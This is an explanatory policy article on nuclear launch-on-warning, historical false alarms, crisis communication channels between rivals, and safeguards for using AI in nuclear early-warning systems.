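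China has promised never to use nuclear weapons first, but a counterstrike against a false alarm would break that promise without anyone in Beijing knowing. The danger may be greatest in a warning system's early years, because new systems tend to give more false alarms, as the Union of Concerned Scientists points out. The Soviet satellites had been in formal service for only nine months when they raised the false alarm of September 1983. Zhou Bo, a retired Chinese senior colonel cited by the Jamestown Foundation, has argued that higher readiness among all the major powers makes false alarms more likely. But the foundation also notes that a research director in China's missile force earned praise for removing security measures that slowed command.

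### The case for keeping the option

Defenders of launch on warning value the doubt it creates for an enemy, even if no president ever uses the option. Silos are fixed targets in known locations. An enemy sure that the missiles would stay in them could plan to destroy them all on the ground, but if the missiles might already have launched, an attack could use up hundreds of warheads on empty silos. A surprise attack could also destroy leaders and communications, and submarines that survive still need an order before they can fire.

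The Pentagon makes a related argument against de-alerting, which means changing forces or procedures so that missiles take longer to launch. It said in 2022 that further de-alerting could give an adversary more reason to attack, or to raise its own readiness as a form of pressure.

But the Pentagon also makes the silos less tempting targets by putting only one warhead on each silo missile in normal times. If an attacker needs two warheads to be reasonably sure of destroying a silo, it must use about 800 to destroy 400, which is a poor trade whether or not the American missiles would fire on warning. This weakens the argument that the missiles must be ready to launch within minutes, though a state with a much larger arsenal than its victim might still accept the trade.

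Some safeguards that officials cite do little to reduce the danger of false alarms. The United States, for example, aims its missiles at the open ocean day to day, so a missile launched by accident would land in the sea. But if a president ordered an attack because of a false warning, the missiles would be aimed at the targets in the war plans.

### The case for dropping it

A false alarm does little harm to a state that does not fire on warning, because its officers wait, no warheads arrive, and no one has done anything irreversible. The Union of Concerned Scientists wants the United States to remove launch-on-warning options from its war plans and take its silo missiles off alert. It argues mainly that high alert raises the chance of a launch by accident, without authorization or on a false warning. It adds that the United States could still deter an attack without these options, because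 submarines at sea are not vulnerable. By its count, submarines within range of their targets carried about as many alert warheads as the silos did, and another four or five submarines at sea could move into range within days.

Firing early would not stop the warheads already in flight. It could destroy only what the enemy had held back. The rule that weighs the harm of waiting (L) against the harm of firing by mistake (C) shows how much the submarines help. It justifies firing only if the probability that the alarm is real exceeds:

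C ÷ (C + L)

If submarines guarantee retaliation, L might be a tenth of C, and a leader should then fire only if the probability that the attack is real is above about 91%. That rules out firing on an ordinary alarm in the crisis month (31%), and even on one that AI has made more credible (82%). It does not rule out firing when satellites and radars both report an attack in a crisis, where the probability reached 99%, though a common-cause failure could produce the same warning. A leader who has given up the option of firing on warning would wait even when both systems report an attack.

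Several people who had worked inside the system also favored a change. Odom later said he would "completely de-alert" and called firing hundreds of warheads on a few minutes' thought "an absurd way to go to war." General Lee Butler, who commanded the bombers and silo missiles in the early 1990s, said the procedures were designed to push a president toward launching before the first enemy warhead arrived. In 2012, a commission led by General James Cartwright, a former head of Strategic Command, proposed giving leaders 24 to 72 hours to decide.

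The time limits also affect warning crews, who have only three or four minutes to decide whether an alarm is genuine. The Union of Concerned Scientists reports that in two American false alarms, crews took eight minutes to sort out confusing data, and their commanders relieved them of duty. The group campaigns against nuclear weapons and gives few details, but if its account is right, the crews lost their posts for taking the time that a doubtful alarm needs.

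The case for waiting also depends on submarines staying hidden. John Shanahan, a retired general, warns in the Arms Control Association's journal that AI able to find submarines or mobile launchers reliably would make a state doubt that it could retaliate after an attack. L in the rule would then rise, and firing on warning would look more reasonable. A country that had dropped launch on warning could lose much of the protection it gained, even if its own policy stayed the same.

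Russia has less reason than the United States to give up the option, since it relies more on silos. The Union of Concerned Scientists therefore wants the United States to act without waiting for Russia. It also hoped that this would persuade China not to put its missiles on alert, but that argument is much weaker now that China has loaded its silos and rehearsed rapid launches.

### Would both sides race to restore the alert?

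Making missiles slower to launch is meant to prevent a war by mistake, but it could also create a new way for one to start. Suppose that Russia and the United States both altered their silo missiles so that getting them ready to launch again took a day. In a serious crisis, each would fear that the other might be ready first and attack while its own missiles could not fire. If one side sent crews to its silos as a precaution, the other's satellites would detect the activity, and its leaders might mistake it for preparation to strike.

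The Union of Concerned Scientists replies that a state without plans for firing on warning would have no reason to put its silo missiles back on alert, because they would not need to be launched within minutes. Submarines weaken the objection further, because an attacker who struck first would still face retaliation from the sea.

Changing war plans would not set off a race, as changing the missiles might, because satellites can't see a plan. But a rival couldn't check that the plan had changed, and a president could reverse it within the hour. Even so, a state can avoid firing on its own false alarm whether or not its rival believes the plan has changed. Most of the protection comes from the change of plans, which a government can make on its own.

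Modifying missiles so that a crew must visit them before they can fire would also protect against hacking. Cartwright's later commission pointed out in 2015 that missiles on alert will launch on a short stream of computer signals, which a hacker might imitate. President George H. W. Bush set a precedent for taking weapons off alert in 1991, when he did so with American bombers, which would now need up to a day to get ready. Bombers were an easier case, however, because commanders can recall them after takeoff.

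### What rivals can tell each other

Governments have built several channels that could correct a false alarm from outside. Each suits a different kind of alarm.

| Arrangement | Past alarm it suits best | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hotline, 1963 | The Soviet fears during Able Archer, 1983 | Exists, with newer equipment |
| Accidents agreement, 1971 | Simulated attack, November 1979 | In force, with no end date |
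| Coded urgent messages, 1976 | Soviet satellite alarm, September 1983 | Not publicly known |
| Launch notifications, 1988 | Soviet submarine launches, March 1980 | Working in March 2026, according to Russia |
| Joint data-exchange center, 2000 | Norwegian rocket, January 1995 | Never opened |
| Chinese notifications | None yet | Formal with Russia, case by case with the United States |

The United States proposed the hotline on 12 December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, and signed the agreement with the Soviet Union the following June, according to the Nautilus Institute's *Nuclear Hotlines*. In the paper behind the proposal, the United States warned that one side could easily mistake the other's accident for a deliberate act (Stanley Center, 2020).

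The hotline was a teletype link, not a telephone, and it was too slow for most missile alarms. The Department of Defense's *Communications Between the US and USSR in Time of Crisis* (1977) estimated that a message of two or three sentences could reach Moscow within five minutes of the president approving it. Translating an incoming message took about ten minutes. A question and its answer would therefore take at least 15 minutes, the whole flight time of a submarine-launched missile, plus the time that leaders in Moscow needed to think. The line was better suited to the slow-building fears of November 1983, when a message about NATO's exercise could have arrived days before it mattered.

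In the 1971 agreement, the two countries promised to tell each other at once about certain dangerous events, such as an unexplained nuclear incident or unidentified objects on their warning systems. The protocol of 1976, which took effect in March 1977, was meant to make those notices faster. Each side held a set of full messages in advance, and the sender had to transmit only a code word and a number:

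| Code | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ATOM 111 | An accident or unauthorized act may have caused a nuclear detonation |
| ATOM 222 | Our warning systems have detected unidentified objects |
| ATOM 333 | We have detected interference with our warning systems or their communications |
| ATOM 444 | A missile of ours without a nuclear weapon has failed and left our territory |
| ATOM 555 | There has been an unexplained nuclear incident, and we ask you to clarify |
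| ATOM 666 | There has been an unexplained nuclear incident, and we want to prevent a misreading of our actions |

A government that received ATOM 222, 333 or 555 had to urgently send any relevant information it had. The National Security Archive believes the protocol may have been entirely secret until 2013.

The codes closely fit several of the known alarms. In September 1983 the Soviet General Staff could have asked the leadership to send ATOM 222, and the Americans would have had to answer. In November 1979 Washington could have used the channel to explain that it had launched fighters in response to a simulated attack. It evidently didn't, since Soviet leaders learned of the alarm from the press and Brezhnev complained. A notice would at least have prevented the quarrel that followed.

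A bare denial is not very convincing, because an attacker would also deny attacking. A denial is more convincing if it includes details the other side can check. If a government sends ATOM 444 and adds where its stray missile will land, the other side can confirm the location by radar within minutes. Asking is also risky, because sending ATOM 222 tells a rival that its opponent is alarmed and may be about to act. And since messages over the link needed approval at the highest levels, the codes could not help with alarms that officers resolved without involving anyone that senior.

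Notice before a launch avoids most of these problems because it arrives when nobody is under pressure. Under the 1988 agreement, Washington and Moscow tell each other at least a day ahead about every test of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile, including the launch and impact areas. Such a notice would probably have prevented the alarm of March 1980, which arose over where four Soviet training missiles were heading. After New START expired, the Russian analyst Igor Korotchenko urged both countries, in TASS's *Russia, US should maintain exchange of ICBM launch notifications*, to keep exchanging the notices. The 1988 agreement is separate from New START and did not expire with it, though Korotchenko linked the notices to that treaty.

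The countries send the notices through two Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, one in each capital, which they agreed to set up in 1987. Gottemoeller and Zhukov (2023), in *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*, concede that it is hard to measure how much the centers have reduced the risk of war. They argue that the routine messages matter in themselves, because they kept a channel open while other contacts became sparse. Staff who exchange messages every week are more likely to reach the right person when something unusual happens.

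The 1988 launch notification agreement would not have prevented the 1995 false alarm, because it covers only American and Russian missiles, and Norway's notice of its launch never reached the right people. As a remedy, Presidents Clinton and Putin agreed in June 2000 to create a joint center in Moscow, where American and Russian officers would sit side by side and share launch data from both countries' warning systems. Officers from the two countries had already done this in Colorado at the turn of the millennium, in case the change of date to 2000 caused computer errors. The Moscow center never opened, first because of disputes over taxes and legal liability and later because relations worsened.

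A shared center would help most with launches by third countries. In 1995, American officers there could have told their Russian colleagues that the rocket was Norwegian and heading north, and they would have had little reason to lie. In September 1983, American officers would have been denying a launch by their own country, which is much less convincing to someone who fears a surprise attack. Still, American satellite data showing no launch would have given Soviet officers a second source to compare with their own, and would have supported Petrov's opinion that the alarm was false.

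China's notices are less regular. It has had a launch-notification agreement with Russia since 2009, but it has none with the United States and has not joined the Hague Code of Conduct, a voluntary accord under which countries announce missile and space launches. When China fired an intercontinental missile into the Pacific in September 2024, it gave the United States some advance notice, while Japan complained of receiving none. Advance notice is becoming more important because a rehearsal for firing on warning involves launching several missiles within a short time, which is also how an attack might begin. The missiles launched in December 2024 flew west across China, so tracking would soon have shown that they threatened nobody. A similar drill over the Pacific would take longer to interpret.

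Trump, Putin and Xi reaffirmed at their November 2026 meeting in Shenzhen that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, according to *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), an article in the Russian state outlet Sputnik. The preamble to the 1987 agreement, published by the Federation of American Scientists, contains the same statement. That agreement also created two staffed offices and a communications line between them.

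### What governments have promised about AI

In Lima on 16 November 2024, President Biden and President Xi affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement was the first of its kind between the two countries, and it is not binding. Shanahan, the retired general, sees it as a first step and doubts that a formal treaty will follow soon.

Other governments have been vaguer. Britain, France and the United States told the United Nations in 2022 that they would keep human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. Their statement did not mention AI. The US State Department put nearly the same sentence into a draft of its political declaration on military AI, but the final text does not mention nuclear weapons, so countries that endorsed it did not thereby promise anything about nuclear warning.

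In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the possible risks of adding AI to nuclear command, control and communications systems. It passed by a wide margin, but the United States and Russia, which own most of the world's nuclear weapons, voted against it. The resolution is a recommendation, so it does not legally bind even the countries that supported it.

American policy in late 2026 still rests largely on the promise in the previous administration's 2022 review to keep a human "in the loop", and on the principles Congress set out in the defense act for 2025. The January 2026 National Defense Strategy does little to update them and, according to the Atlantic Council's *Why US strategic nuclear forces must expand after New START* (2026), largely avoids details of nuclear policy. The Pentagon's AI strategy, also from January, calls for faster adoption of AI across the military.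 A February 2026 roundtable held by the Federation of American Scientists concluded that testing and agreed norms were falling behind the uses that people were already developing.

Experts disagree about how far AI has spread into nuclear command systems. Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into these systems. Five months later, participants in the roundtable assumed that AI was already part of some components. Shanahan and the participants were probably defining nuclear command differently, since the participants included situation monitoring and maintenance. A government's promise to keep AI out of "nuclear command" could therefore mean very different things depending on which definition it uses.

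### Why control of the launch is not enough

The yearly chance that a false alarm starts a war can be written as:

N × q × f

N is the number of serious false alarms a year, q the share that officers fail to catch, and f the chance that a leader launches in response to one they miss. A promise of human control concerns only f. It guarantees that a person decides whether to launch, but it does not make that person less likely to decide wrongly, and it does not change N or q.

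Suppose officers fail to catch one serious false alarm in 100, and a fused AI display, which hides disagreements between sensors, raises the rate to one in 20. The leader would then receive false warnings five times as often, even though the government had fully kept its promise. If the leader also trusted the new system more, f would rise too.

For this reason, Shanahan wants governments to study every system that informs decisions about using nuclear weapons, including ordinary intelligence tools. He doubts that leaders would have time in a real crisis to ask how AI had shaped the advice they received.

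### Safeguards inside the warning system

The most valuable technical proposal is to assess each kind of sensor's data separately, because this preserves dual phenomenology. One program would analyze the infrared data and another the radar data, and officers would see both results before any combined score.

The programs would need three possible answers: "missile detected," "no missile detected," and "not able to see yet." A radar's failure to detect a missile is evidence against an attack only if the radar could have seen one by then. An officer who took the lack of a detection as reassurance while the missile was still below the radar's horizon could dismiss a real attack.

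Requiring separate confirmation from two sensors leaves more real attacks unconfirmed. If each sensor detects 99% of attacks, both will detect only about 98%, so the share that goes unconfirmed rises from 1% to about 2%. How much this matters depends on launch policy. A state that can retaliate after an attack would lose some silo missiles if a real warning went unconfirmed. A state that relies on firing first would lose much more, so it will be more tempted to accept a single score that fuses the sensors' data.

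Traceable data would let an officer follow a claim back to the satellite, radar or report it came from. The officer has little time to do this during an alarm, so the software should do part of the work beforehand, above all by counting sources. A display that read "three reports, one source" would have exposed repetition such as several AI summaries describing a single fictional event. Analysts would add to this record by disclosing any use of generative AI, as Shanahan proposes. Traceability does not help if the original source is wrong or the software mislabels where the data came from.

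A warning center should also be able to work with its AI switched off. The roundtable wanted redundant systems wherever AI might add to nuclear risk. The backup computer that NORAD used after the alarms of June 1980 is a precedent. Preparing the crews is harder. If a filter has removed most false tracks for years, crews who lose it will face a large number of tracks that they have no practice in sorting. Commanders would have to run regular shifts without the filter and be able to raise the detection threshold when it fails. Both measures cost money and reduce sensitivity somewhat.

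Engineers can also test the system with deliberate faults. They insert a false track, corrupt a message or remove a sensor, and record whether the crew notices. The roundtable considered ordinary procurement tests inadequate because AI models can be very good at one task and unexpectedly bad at a similar one.

To be 95% confident that a crew misses fewer than one in 100 injected faults, testers would need about 300 trials without a miss. At one trial a week, that would take nearly six years. Ten crews each doing one a week could finish in about seven months, which is feasible, if the crews were similar enough to count together. The tests would not reveal errors that occur a few times in a million, such as those in which both sensor channels fail together, so separate verdicts would still be needed.

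The tests can themselves cause a false alarm, as they did when they leaked into the live system in 1979 and 1980, so they should run on a duplicate system with no connection to the live one. But crews behave differently when they know that a warning is a drill. Nobody was alarmed during the test of 6 March 1980 because everyone knew it was a test. Commanders can get closer to real conditions by mixing faults into long simulated shifts at unpredictable times, so that the crew knows it is in a simulator but not whether the next warning is meant to be false.

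People also tend to use tools for jobs they weren't built for. The roundtable proposed "firebreaks", under which a program approved for maintenance or sorting images could not be used for warning or decision support without a new review, tests and permission. This seems to take few resources, and it addresses a weakness of current rules, since the software in the Defense Innovation Unit's 2026 call is meant for space and missile threats in general.

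Participants also warned against using all the time that AI saves to respond faster. One panelist argued that slowness can itself calm a crisis, because messages between governments pass through people. Commanders could write procedures that keep the schedule the same length and give any minutes saved in analysis to the officers and the president.

### Could rivals share their failures?

The case for reporting failures within one country is strong, and the roundtable recommended that the government, AI developers, national laboratories and military operators share incident reports. An error in an intelligence chatbot may have the same cause as one in a warning summary, but the people who run the warning system will not hear of the chatbot's error unless someone tells them. People will report honestly only if reports do not end careers. If commanders did dismiss crews for taking eight minutes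 over a false alarm, other crews would have learned to keep quiet.

Sharing the details of false alarms is much harder between rivals. A detailed account of what fooled a satellite also shows how to fool it again, and the angry exchange of 1979 shows how quickly an admitted error becomes a political argument. The two sides also could not check each other's software. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) explains that arms control has relied on physical measurements. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors could measure neutrons to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same. No comparable measurement exists for AI, because no test of a model's inner workings yet convinces experts in general that the model is safe.

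Fujimoto and Benz see more promise for now in confidence-building measures, which rely on openness instead of inspection. Governments could start by disclosing early-warning failures that no longer reveal much. Russia could publish its inquiry into the 1983 alarm, and the United States could publish its full investigation of the November 1979 alarm. For current systems, each side could describe a general type of error, such as sunlight reflecting at a particular angle near an equinox, without saying which satellite it affected or how engineers fixed it.
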